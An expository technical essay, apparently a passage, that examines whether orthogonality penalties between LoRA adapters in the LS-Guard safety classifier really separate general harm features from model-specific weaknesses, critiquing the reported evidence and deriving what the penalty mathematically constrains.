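# Whether orthogonality penalties separate shared from model-specific features in safety classifiers

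## Shared and model-specific parts in a safety classifier

A safety classifier, often called a guardrail, is a model that labels the text going into or coming out of a language model as safe or unsafe. It runs beside the language model it protects (the subject model) and does not change that model's weights. Some recent classifiers have two trained components. Developers train a shared component on data from several subject models, hoping it will learn features of harm in general. They train a model-specific component on data from one subject model, hoping it will learn that model's own weaknesses. An orthogonality penalty, a loss term that grows when the two components use overlapping directions, pushes them apart during training. Researchers tend to describe the result as disentangled, which would mean that each component carries its own factor and not the other's. It is not obvious that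 a penalty on overlap can achieve this, partly because "overlap" can mean several different things.

### What a safety classifier does, and why fit one to a single model

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical set of open, general-purpose safety classifiers. The generative version is a language model fine-tuned on about 1.19 million labeled examples. It outputs one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or self-harm. The controversial label covers content on which reasonable policies differ, so a company can run the classifier in a strict mode that treats this content as unsafe or a loose mode that allows it. To keep the label from depending on surface words, the team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form. For example, they paired a request for how to make a bomb with one for how to make a cake, so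 that the word "make" alone doesn't predict the label.

A uniform safety classifier treats a query the same way whichever language model it guards. Liang and Liao (2026) argue in *LS-Guard* that the classification should depend on the model. In their example, a query about self-harm is dangerous whichever model receives it, but the risk of a query about money laundering varies because one model may refuse and another comply. A uniform classifier must either block the money laundering query for every model, including those that would have handled it well, or allow it for every model.

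Some independent evidence suggests that the subject model matters. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected responses from eight language models to the same 6,795 harmful queries, each with retrieved documents attached, and measured how often a classifier changed its verdict on a response depending on whether it saw those documents along with the query. The rate varied widely with the model that wrote the response, but the ranking of the models also changed from classifier to classifier. Responses from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest reversals in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in GPT-oss-20B. So at least some of what looks specific to a subject model also depends on the classifier, and a model-specific component could easily capture that interaction.

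A safety classifier can be tied much more closely to one model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system whose first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal activations of Anthropic's language model, Claude, as input. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. It is specific to the network whose activations it was trained on. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, by Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025), also describes small modules that reuse the base model's internal representations. "Disentangled" in the title means that the safety computation is kept apart from the base model. Anyone can check this separation in the architecture, but it is much weaker than separating shared knowledge from model-specific knowledge.

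Liang and Liao's classifier takes only text as input and has no access to the subject model's internals. Its shared and model-specific components are both parts of its own network. It has both because a separate classifier for each subject model would have to relearn what makes a request harmful across all models.

### Activations, directions and adapters

When a network processes text, each layer produces a list of *d* numbers, called its activations, where *d* is in the thousands for current language models. This list is a point in *d*-dimensional space. Some properties of the text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space, so the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the text has that property. We measure how far by taking the dot product of the activations and the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

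In a two-dimensional example, *u* = (0.6, 0.8) stands for harm in general and *v* = (0.8, −0.6) for a weakness of one subject model. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthogonal, or perpendicular. An input with activations (2, 1) has a reading of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along *u* and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 along *v*. Adding 5*v* changes the activations to (6, −2) and raises the reading along *v* to 6, but the reading along *u* is still 2. Orthogonality is appealing because a change along one direction doesn't affect the reading along the other.

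Even when the directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the readings along them can carry the same information, depending on the data. For example, if three inputs have readings of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) along *u* and *v*, anyone who knows one reading knows the other.

A component of a classifier normally uses more than one direction. The subspace that a group of vectors spans is everything one can reach by scaling and adding them, and two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other, as a vertical line is to the floor. (Two walls that meet at a right angle do not qualify, because they share the line of the corner.)

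In Liang and Liao's classifier the components are LoRA adapters; the name stands for low-rank adaptation. A layer multiplies its input *x* by a large weight matrix *W*. Retraining all of *W* is expensive, so the developer freezes it and trains a small correction alongside, which gives

$$Wx + BAx .$$

Here *A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns, with *r* far smaller than the width of the layer. *A* first computes *r* dot products with the input, like those above, and *B* then uses the results as weights to sum its *r* columns into a full-width vector. For a square layer of width 4,096 and *r* = 8, *W* has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The adapter's contribution to the layer's output lies in a subspace of at most eight dimensions, so there is plenty of room for one shared adapter and several model-specific ones to use mutually orthogonal subspaces.

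### Where the shared-plus-private design comes from

The design comes from psychological testing. Psychologists extract underlying factors from people's test scores, and Tucker (1958), in *An Inter-Battery Method of Factor Analysis*, wanted to know how stable those factors are when one selects different tests. In Tucker's method one sample of people takes two batteries of tests, and the factors come only from correlations between one battery and the other, so anything peculiar to a single battery drops out. Kristof (1965), in *Orthogonal Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, kept what Tucker's method discards, with a procedure that yields both the common factors and the factors specific to each battery. In modern notation, which *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) sets out, the scores on the two batteries are

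$$x^{(1)} = W_{10}z_0 + W_{11}z_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x^{(2)} = W_{20}z_0 + W_{22}z_2 + \text{noise},$$

where $z_0$ is shared and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are specific. The separation comes from what is absent: $z_2$ has no place in the first equation and $z_1$ none in the second.

In factor analysis, factors are "orthogonal" when their scores are uncorrelated across people. The penalties that machine-learning researchers used between 2010 and 2017 are close to this meaning because they compare the components' outputs over many examples. Liang and Liao's penalty instead compares the adapters' weights.

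Salzmann, Ek and colleagues (2010), in *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces*, introduced an orthogonality penalty for data with two or more "views", such as an image of a person and the person's pose. They said earlier ways of splitting the views into shared and private parts were very sensitive to settings and initialization. They hoped orthogonality would remove redundancy between the shared and private spaces, and among the private ones, so that whatever the views have in common would end up in the shared space. The penalty could not do this alone, because a component that is zero everywhere satisfies it perfectly. They therefore added a term that preserves the energy of the data and another that favors few dimensions.

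Salzmann and colleagues use a circle as a toy example. One view records a point's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, so knowing one leaves at most two candidates for the other. The trained model found one shared dimension plus a private dimension for each view, which resolves the remaining ambiguity. The circle also shows a weakness of criteria based on correlation alone, though Salzmann and colleagues used it for another purpose. When points are spread evenly around the circle, the two positions are uncorrelated, so such a criterion would find nothing shared even though each position narrows down the other.

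Six years later, in *Multi-view Learning as a Nonparametric Nonlinear Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, Damianou, Lawrence and Ek (2016) wrote that the 2010 method had needed a rather ad hoc annealing scheme, and that constraining the subspaces to be orthogonal in this kind of probabilistic model "lacks theoretical support". Carl Henrik Ek co-wrote both papers.

The penalty was in use in deep learning by 2016, when *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues) applied it to training on labeled images from one domain, such as synthetic traffic signs, and classifying unlabeled images from another, such as photographs of real signs. Each domain has a private encoder, both domains use a shared encoder, and a decoder rebuilds each image from the sum of its private and shared codes. The orthogonality penalty is meant to make the private and shared encoders "encode different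 aspects of the inputs", while a separate similarity term makes the shared codes of the two domains look alike. Removing the orthogonality penalty lowered accuracy on all four classification tasks in the comparison, by between 1.1 and 3.0 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the penalty helps, but only indirect evidence about what each encoder represents.

Their network also predicts the label from the shared code alone, so the private code can hold information about backgrounds and lighting. In Liang and Liao's classifier, both components contribute to the verdict, so the classification loss does much less to push a general feature into one component rather than the other.

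*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) raised the further concern that, with several target domains, the soft constraint in Domain Separation Networks may be too weak to remove redundancy or to disentangle the private spaces from one another. The original penalty compares each private space with the shared one, but not with the other private spaces.

Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, explain most clearly what the adversary and the orthogonality penalty each do. They trained networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones in 16 collections. The word "infantile", for example, is an insult in a film review but neutral in a review of a baby cart. It belongs in the private layer for films, but in a plain shared-private network it also appeared in the shared layer. To prevent this, they trained a discriminator to guess which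 collection a review came from using the shared features, and adjusted the shared layer until the discriminator failed. This adversarial training still allows features useful for every collection to appear in both the shared and private layers, so they added the orthogonality penalty to remove the duplicates.

With both terms, the average error fell from 14.9 to 13.9 percent. Liu and colleagues also trained on 15 of the 16 tasks, froze the shared layer, and reused it with a new output layer on the remaining task. Averaged over all 16 choices of held-out task, the error was 14.7 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for a shared layer trained without the two terms. Both comparisons introduce the two terms at the same time, so neither improvement can be attributed to the orthogonality penalty alone. Liang and Liao's loss keeps the orthogonality penalty but replaces the adversary with a term that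 holds the shared component near its starting point.

### Five claims inside "isolate"

If the penalty makes the two components orthogonal, someone might say that training has separated general features of harm from one model's weaknesses. That statement could mean any of five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

The most modest claim about the shared and model-specific parts is that they do not duplicate each other. Salzmann and colleagues wanted this, and Liang and Liao mean it when they call the interactions between their components "complementary rather than redundant". The claim can mean either that the parts share no direction or that they share no information. If two parts use perpendicular directions and their readings on three inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), they share no direction but carry the same information.

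People usually also mean that each part carries its own factor and little of the other. This is disentanglement in the strict sense, and a split can avoid all duplication without achieving it. For example, the shared component might hold the features for violence and fraud, while one model's component holds the features for self-harm. No feature appears twice, but self-harm is dangerous with any model, so its features belong in the shared component. Information about one factor in the component intended for another is called leakage, and "infantile" in the shared layer was an example.

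Transfer is the further claim that the shared part works for subject models that were absent from training. The frozen-layer experiment of Liu and colleagues is a good template for testing it. Transfer does not require a clean split, since a shared component may contain quirks of its training models that do no harm on other models. A split that looks clean on the training models may still fail to transfer, because what three models have in common may be common to those three only. Tucker raised this worry long ago about the selection of tests.

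A developer who wants to add or replace one model's component relies on a further assumption, that changing one part doesn't affect how the other works. Liang and Liao's promise of "plug-in adaptation to new models" depends on this assumption. In the arithmetic with *u* and *v*, adding 5*v* left the reading along *u* at 2, but that shows the parts are independent only at that layer. If a later layer multiplies the two readings, adding 5*v* raises the product from 2 to 12, even though the reading for general harm is still 2. Language models have many nonlinear steps in which such interactions can arise.

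Finally, "isolate" suggests that the component is definite, so retraining from a different random start should give the same split. A component is called identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix it uniquely, up to stated ambiguities. Orthogonality alone does not ensure this, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are just as perpendicular as *u* and *v*. Kristof already allowed any suitable rotation of the factors, provided that the common ones stayed common and the specific ones specific. Rotation within a part is harmless for most purposes, but it is a problem if content moves from one part to the other between runs. Damianou and colleagues point out that factor analysis in general has infinitely many solutions that are equivalent under the model, so choosing among them takes additional information. A developer who only wants fewer missed attacks may not care, because two runs with different splits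 could be equally accurate. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read the model-specific component as a description of that model's weaknesses, since the description would depend on the random seed.

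## LS-Guard and the evidence its authors offer

According to Liang and Liao, LS-Guard's regularizers separate general safety knowledge from the vulnerabilities of individual models. Their evidence consists of accuracy comparisons, experiments that remove or reweight the adapters, and a plot of the adapters' parameters. Most of it concerns how well the whole classifier works rather than what each part contains.

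### How LS-Guard works

Training begins with a stage that Liang and Liao call profiling. They send malicious queries to six subject models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Plus and Gemma-1.1-7B, all from 2023 or 2024) and collect the responses. The queries come from a dataset of 34,248 labeled prompts and exchanges, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Aegis2.0*. A jury of three other language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-Nemo and Gemma-2-27B) then labels each pair of query and response as safe or assigns it a category of harm. The same query can get different labels for different subject models, because one may refuse and another comply.

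Human evaluators checked 100 of these labels and judged 94.5 percent correct. Their agreement was only moderate by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (0.52, where 1 is perfect). But kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer is the same. Two evaluators who both rejected three labels and disagreed about five others would produce the 94.5 percent and the 0.52 while agreeing on 95 of the 100 labels. The sample size is a bigger problem, because 100 labels across six subject models is about 17 per model, too few to show whether the jury is more lenient with one model than with another.

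The classifier itself is Llama-3-8B-Instruct with frozen weights, plus LoRA adapters. There is one shared adapter, which Liang and Liao call the central expert, and one model-specific adapter for each of the six subject models. All have rank 16 and attach to every linear layer, so each comes to about 42 million numbers, or half a percent of the frozen model. The training loss has three terms:

$$L_{total} = L_{lm} + \alpha L_{orth} + \beta L_{stab}.$$

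$L_{lm}$ is the ordinary language-modeling loss, which falls as the classifier gets better at producing the right label. $L_{orth}$ is the orthogonality penalty, which covers every pair of adapters and so pushes the model-specific adapters away from each other and from the shared one. $L_{stab}$ grows as the shared adapter moves away from its starting point, which Liang and Liao describe as an initial shared safety representation. But they also say this adapter follows the standard LoRA formulation, and a standard LoRA adapter starts out contributing nothing. Unless they trained the shared adapter beforehand, $L_{stab}$ only keeps the adapter's contribution small.

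To classify text for subject model *m*, LS-Guard uses the shared adapter and that model's own adapter, and ignores the other five. The output of each layer is

$$Wx + \gamma\,\mathrm{LoRA}_c(x) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{LoRA}_m(x),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the mix. At $\gamma = 1$ only the shared adapter contributes, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the model's own.

### Accuracy against other classifiers

Liang and Liao compare LS-Guard with ten other classifiers. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags). In the table, AegisGuard is a single-adapter classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained on their own dataset, and LoRA-Guard is another adapter-based design. The last two columns give LS-Guard's scores with one kind of adapter removed.

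| Subject model | LS-Guard (F1) | Best other classifier | No shared adapter | No model-specific adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.890 | 0.870 (AegisGuard) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.883 | 0.880 (AegisGuard) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.876 | 0.877 (LoRA-Guard) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.960 | 0.969 (AegisGuard) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.978 | 0.975 (AegisGuard) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
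| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.974 | 0.971 (AegisGuard) | 0.94 | 0.95 |

LS-Guard has the highest F1 for four of the six subject models and the highest area under the precision-recall curve for three. Its F1 lead is 0.020 for GPT-3.5 but 0.003 for each of the other three models where it leads. Ghosh and colleagues trained very similar adapters, also of rank 16 and on the next version of the same language model, three times for each setting. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.000 to 0.021, depending on the setting and the test set. A lead of 0.003 could easily come from the choice of random seed, and Liang and Liao report no repeated runs.

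F1 varies more across subject models for the five general-purpose classifiers that Liang and Liao used off the shelf. WildGuard, the best of these, has an F1 of 0.840 for Mistral-7B and 0.249 for Claude. They take such differences as evidence that a single classifier cannot protect every subject model. But F1 depends heavily on how often the subject model gives unsafe responses, and they do not report this rate. For example, a classifier that flags every exchange has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of exchanges that are unsafe. Its F1 is 0.82 if seven in ten exchanges are unsafe, but 0.25 if only one in seven is.

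Real classifiers do judge responses partly by the query. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Llama Guard 3 on exchanges with blank responses, which could not be unsafe. The classifier gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9 percent after a harmless query and 16.4 percent after a harmful one. A classifier that does this will do badly on any subject model that usually refuses.

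The same study does support the motivation for LS-Guard. When the researchers split a set of adversarial exchanges by the model that wrote the response, the F1 of one early Aegis classifier ranged from 31.2 percent for Llama 2 to 89.3 percent for Zephyr. WildGuard varied much less, from 80.0 to 94.5 percent, which the researchers attribute to its training on responses from a more varied set of models. That suggests that training one classifier on responses from many models could be a simpler remedy than separate adapters.

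Some of the baseline figures in the LS-Guard comparison also need checking. Six of the ten baseline scores for GPT-3.5 match, to three decimals, scores that Ghosh and colleagues published for classifying prompts alone, a task that doesn't involve GPT-3.5. If Liang and Liao reused those scores, their largest lead may come from comparing results on different tasks. For each of the five general-purpose classifiers, the F1 for Claude is also three tenths of the F1 for Llama-3-8B, to within 0.001. Classifiers that differ so much in quality would not normally all lose the same proportion of their score. The code and data are public, so someone could check whether both patterns have a simple explanation.

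Tests on other datasets are stronger evidence for LS-Guard. Liang and Liao used the test sets of BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, with GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as subject models. LS-Guard beat all three baselines in every comparison, and its F1 was 0.012 to 0.043 higher than AegisGuard's. These tests did not include LoRA-Guard or the safety adapters of Krishna and colleagues, both of which did well in the main comparison.

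These results test transfer only to new sources of queries, because LS-Guard was already trained on the three subject models. It is also unclear which models wrote the responses that LS-Guard classified. The published responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B and those in ToxicChat from Vicuna, and neither is among the six subject models. If Liang and Liao kept those responses, the adapter for GPT-3.5 classified text that GPT-3.5 didn't write, so information about GPT-3.5's weaknesses can hardly explain the gain. If they collected new responses, they also needed new labels, but they don't describe collecting or labeling any.

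### Removing, mixing and separating the adapters

The removal experiments test more directly what each part does. F1 falls by 0.029 on average without the shared adapter and by 0.022 without the model-specific ones. Liang and Liao conclude that the shared adapter is the foundation, although removing the model-specific adapters hurts performance more for Llama-3-8B. Either removal lowers every score for every subject model, which is some evidence that the parts do not merely duplicate each other.

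The removal experiment would be stronger evidence if the full classifier did not have two adapters while the reduced versions have one. A single adapter of rank 32 would have been a fair comparison, but Liang and Liao do not report one. For all six subject models, their results show AegisGuard, which has one adapter of the usual kind, equaling or beating the version of LS-Guard with only a shared adapter, by as much as 0.030. So a single adapter can do better than the removal experiment implies.

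The experiment is even less informative about disentanglement in the strict sense. Liang and Liao removed one kind of adapter before training, so the other kind could learn whatever the missing one would have held. The scores do show that either kind alone can learn to detect harm nearly as well as the two together. Without the shared adapter, the F1 for GPT-3.5 is still 0.86.

The mixing experiment is a better guide to what the two adapters encode, because they were trained together under the penalty. Liang and Liao varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for three subject models. F1 peaks near $\gamma = 0.7$ but stays at roughly 0.84 or higher throughout, even at $\gamma = 0$, where the shared adapter contributes nothing. If only the shared adapter encoded general features of harm, one would expect a much larger drop in F1 at $\gamma = 0$.

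The model-specific adapters may also contain general features of harm, which would be leakage. Or these features may be mostly in the frozen model rather than in either adapter. Ghosh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a safety classifier with only written instructions, before any training on their data, and its F1 averaged 0.738 over four tests. Training an adapter on their dataset raised this to 0.803. LS-Guard's frozen model is the previous version of Llama, so it probably also recognizes a good deal of harm by itself, and both adapters may be correcting an ability it already had.

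The position of the peak at 0.7 depends partly on the size of the adapters' outputs, so it does not show that about 70 percent of the relevant knowledge is shared. If $L_{stab}$ keeps the shared adapter's output small, a higher $\gamma$ compensates. A peak between the extremes can also occur when the adapters hold the same factors, because averaging two classifiers that make different mistakes often beats either one, even when both have learned the same features from slightly different data.

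Liang and Liao also varied the weights of the two regularizers. As $\alpha$ rises from 0, performance improves up to a point and then declines. They take this as a sign that moderate orthogonality disentangles the shared and model-specific subspaces. The result is reasonable evidence that some amount of the penalty helps accuracy, but plain regularizers such as weight decay give the same curve, because a small amount reduces overfitting and a large amount prevents learning. The orthogonality penalty also falls when the adapters' weights shrink, whatever their directions, so it may work partly as weight decay.

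The results for $\beta$ follow a similar pattern. Liang and Liao say that without the stability term the shared adapter is less useful for held-out subject models, but they give no score for a held-out model. Such a score would be direct evidence about transfer to new models.

Liang and Liao also plot parameters of the shared adapter and of the adapters for GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B using t-SNE, a method for laying out high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbors stay close. The four groups overlap in a version of LS-Guard without the two regularizers and form separate clusters in the full version. Liang and Liao interpret this as a separation of shared and idiosyncratic subspaces.

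The loss penalizes overlap between the adapters' weights, so successful optimization should separate them. At most, the plot supports the weakest claim, that the adapters share few directions. Even this is uncertain, because the comparison removes both regularizers at once. Different parameters can also produce the same behavior. For example, doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves the product *BA* unchanged.

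The overlap in the version without regularizers may be the more interesting part of the plot. If adapters for different subject models end up with similar parameters when no penalty pushes them apart, each model's data may contain much the same information. The penalty would then be forcing differences that have little basis in the data, and the split could depend a lot on the random seed. Liang and Liao report no comparison between seeds, no probes and no swap tests.

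### What a model-specific adapter could learn from these data

Even if the adapters do hold different information, it is unclear what the model-specific ones would capture. The jury applies the same labeling rule to all six subject models and bases each label on both the query and the response. A classifier that receives both does not need information about which model it is protecting, because working instructions for money laundering are unsafe whichever model wrote them. The model's identity matters when the classifier receives only the query and has to predict whether that model will comply, as in Liang and Liao's money-laundering example. But their training dialogues include the response, and they do not report separate scores for queries and responses.

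No classifier is perfect, so a model-specific adapter could still improve accuracy on full exchanges, for example by learning how often its subject model gives unsafe responses. These rates probably differ a lot between models. Ghosh and colleagues found that Mistral-7B complied with many harmful queries, and added 5,200 artificial refusals from another model to balance their dataset. Suppose that 70 percent of Mistral's responses are unsafe and 10 percent of Claude's. If the text of an exchange is equally typical of safe and unsafe cases, a well-calibrated classifier should put the probability that it is unsafe at 70 percent for Mistral and 10 percent for Claude. An adapter can do this by shifting the classifier's threshold by a fixed amount for each subject model. That would improve accuracy, but the shift contains no information about which attacks work on Mistral.

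Writing style is another candidate. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to guess which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for random guessing. For four smaller models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, accuracy was 96.3 percent, and it stayed between 88 and 99 percent when the test prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts. Telling the models to write in plain text without formatting lowered it only to 91.4 percent. Shuffling the words of each response made little difference, which means that much of the signal is in the words each model prefers.

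Sun and colleagues used ordinary prompts, but there is no obvious reason why responses to harmful ones would be harder to tell apart. Habits that appear in all of a model's responses don't help separate its safe responses from its unsafe ones, but its stock phrases for refusing help a great deal. An adapter that has learned how Claude 3.5 Sonnet words a refusal will score well and will have learned something specific to Claude. That is hard to call a vulnerability, though, and the adapter may become less accurate when a new version of Claude words its refusals differently.

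Style also gives the shared adapter a way to pick up model-specific information. The adapter is trained on responses from all six subject models. If it can tell from word choice which model wrote a response, it can apply that model's rate of unsafe responses without the model-specific adapter. Liu, Qiu and Huang used an adversary in their review classifiers to counter this sort of leakage. LS-Guard has no adversary, and a penalty on weights does not replace one.

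The labels may also vary with the subject model for reasons unrelated to safety. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a jury of language models can bring its members' biases into the data. Two members of the LS-Guard jury are Mistral models and the third is a Gemma model, and the subject models include Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. If the jurors are lenient toward text that resembles their own, the adapters for those two models will learn that leniency as if it reflected actual safety. Nobody has shown that this happens here, but 17 checked labels per model are too few to rule it out.

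Much of this matters little to someone who only wants a more accurate classifier. An operator knows which subject model is running and may as well use that knowledge, even if it amounts to a better threshold. The modular design is also practical because, when a subject model changes, the operator can profile it again and retrain only its adapter, which takes much less compute than retraining everything.

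This depends on the claim that one part can change without disrupting the others, but Liang and Liao report no experiment in which they refresh an adapter or add a seventh subject model. If joint training had put the features for recognizing self-harm in the six model-specific adapters, a seventh model's adapter would have to learn them again from that model's data alone.

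## What the penalty constrains

LS-Guard's orthogonality penalty depends only on the adapters' weights, not on prompts, responses or labels, so its guarantee can be derived from the formula alone. A penalty of zero guarantees that the adapters' outputs lie in perpendicular directions, but those outputs can still depend on exactly the same input features.

### From the formula to a condition on directions

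Adapter $i$ adds the update $\Delta W_i = B_iA_i$ to a frozen weight matrix. For one layer and one pair of adapters, the penalty is

$$\|\Delta W_i^\top \Delta W_j\|_F^2 = \|A_i^\top (B_i^\top B_j) A_j\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each row of $A_i$ is an input direction that the adapter reads, and each column of $B_i$ is an output direction that it writes to. The matrix in the middle, $B_i^\top B_j$, is a 16-by-16 table of dot products between the columns of one $B$ and the columns of the other.

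Suppose both $A$ matrices have full row rank, meaning no row is a combination of the others. This almost always holds in standard LoRA training, which starts from a random $A$. Then $A_iA_i^\top$ and $A_jA_j^\top$ have inverses. Multiplying $A_i^\top (B_i^\top B_j) A_j$ by $(A_iA_i^\top)^{-1}A_i$ on the left and by $A_j^\top(A_jA_j^\top)^{-1}$ on the right gives $B_i^\top B_j$. So the penalty is zero exactly when $B_i^\top B_j = 0$, that is, when every output direction of one adapter is perpendicular to every output direction of the other.

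As a condition on outputs, this is very strict. For any inputs $x$ and $y$, the vectors $\Delta W_i x$ and $\Delta W_j y$ are perpendicular, even if $x$ and $y$ come from unrelated texts. As a condition on inputs it is empty, and this is true of nonzero values of the penalty too. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(B_i^\top B_j)^\top (A_iA_i^\top)(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_j^\top)\right],$$

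where tr adds up the diagonal entries. $A_i$ appears only next to itself, and so does $A_j$. The product $A_iA_j^\top$, which would measure whether the two adapters read the same input directions, does not appear at all.

The penalty is also symmetric, so it would stay the same if the shared adapter and a model-specific adapter swapped all their weights. It therefore cannot direct general features of harm to the shared adapter; only the training data and the other loss terms can.

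The penalty also falls when the adapters shrink. Halving both updates divides it by 16 without changing any angle, so a developer who wants to measure the angles needs to divide out the updates' lengths first.

### One feature in two adapters

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let $x_1$ be a feature that is high when a text asks about methods of self-harm. Suppose the shared adapter ($c$) and one model-specific adapter ($m$) have the weights

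$$A_c = A_m = [1\;\;0], \qquad B_c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_m = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shared adapter outputs $(x_1, 0)$ and the model-specific adapter outputs $(0, x_1)$. Since $B_c^\top B_m = 0$, the penalty is zero. Yet both adapters output the same feature, and the next layer can add the two copies or use either one alone.

The example is tiny, but there are reasons to expect a similar result from training. Self-harm requests are dangerous in every subject model's data, so the classification loss pushes both adapters to pick up the feature. Weight decay also favors splitting the feature between them, because its penalty grows with the square of the weights. If a later layer needs a total contribution of 1, one adapter supplying all of it incurs a penalty of 1, while two adapters supplying half each incur 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Duplication would also be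 consistent with the modest loss of accuracy that Liang and Liao found when they gave the shared adapter no weight.

The penalty can also be positive when the adapters have no features in common. Suppose the shared adapter reads $x_1$, the model-specific adapter reads $x_2$, a phrasing that tends to get past one subject model, and both write to the direction $(1, 0)$, which later layers use as evidence that a text is unsafe. This is the division of labor the designer wanted, and the overlap in output is harmless, but the penalty is 1, whereas it was 0 for a complete duplicate. The penalty does not prevent this division of labor, because the model-specific adapter can use another output direction.

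### Other ways to penalize overlap

Several other constraints are also called orthogonality. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, penalize overlap between $A$ matrices. They store each document in its own adapter and want to keep question-answering skill in a separate one, so they add $\|A_TA_K^\top\|_F^2$ to the loss, where $T$ stands for the task and $K$ for the document's knowledge. This term compares input directions, which LS-Guard's formula does not do. In the self-harm example the term equals 1, so it would discourage the duplicate.

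Two adapters can also pass the test while holding identical information. This happens if one reads $x_1$ and the other reads $x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different features that always have the same value in the data.

A weaker constraint treats each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and penalizes the dot product of two lists. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, uses this form. The dot product equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W_i^\top \Delta W_j)$, so it puts a limit on the diagonal sum of a matrix whose every entry LS-Guard's penalty pushes toward zero. For LoRA adapters, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, write it, apart from a scale factor, as

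$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\right].$$

The penalty is zero if the output directions are perpendicular, if the input directions are perpendicular, or if positive and negative overlaps cancel. They cancel, for example, when one matrix returns its input $(x_1, x_2)$ unchanged and the other returns $(x_1, -x_2)$. Written as lists, the matrices' entries are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are perpendicular, but both matrices give the same output on the input (1, 0).

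Other penalties compare activations, so they depend on data. One version penalizes the dot product of two components' outputs on the same input. In the self-harm example this is $(x_1, 0)\cdot(0, x_1) = 0$, so this version doesn't penalize the duplicate either. Another version uses the cross-covariance, which measures whether any output of one component varies together with any output of the other across many inputs. The first output of the shared adapter and the second output of the model-specific adapter are both $x_1$, so their covariance is the variance of $x_1$, and the penalty is positive. The orthogonality penalty in Domain Separation Networks is close to this version, so it would penalize the duplicate that LS-Guard's penalty misses.

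The table gives the value of each penalty for two kinds of duplication. In both cases the adapters write to perpendicular directions.

| What the penalty compares | Both adapters read $x_1$ | One reads $x_1$, the other $x_2$, and $x_1 = x_2$ in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Output directions, as in LS-Guard | 0 | 0 |
| Input directions | positive | 0 |
| Flattened weights | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs on the same input | 0 | 0 |
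| Cross-covariance of outputs | positive | positive |

A developer can also impose orthogonality by construction. In the hard version of their method, Su and colleagues find all input directions perpendicular to those of the trained task adapter and let the document adapters use only those directions. This removes all overlap, so no penalty is needed. But the hard version constrains the same thing as the penalty, only more strictly, so it also fails to separate features that always agree.

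*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes GuardSpace, a method that uses data to choose the constraint. It projects adapter updates so that fine-tuning does not alter a model's safe outputs on harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on math problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 3.6 percent with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4 percent with the best earlier method. GuardSpace has another component besides the projection, which may account for some of the improvement. The projection aims to preserve behavior on a known set of prompts, a much more definite goal than keeping two sets of weights perpendicular.

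### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

Some of the confusion comes from using "orthogonal", "uncorrelated" and "independent" almost interchangeably. Orthogonality is a property of two directions and doesn't depend on the data. Two readings are uncorrelated if, across the data, high values of one don't come with higher or lower values of the other on average. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Disentanglement needs something close to independence, but LS-Guard's penalty provides only orthogonality.

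The link between the first two is a short formula. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations $x$, the readings along directions $u$ and $v$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{cov}(u\cdot x,\; v\cdot x) = u^\top \Sigma\, v .$$

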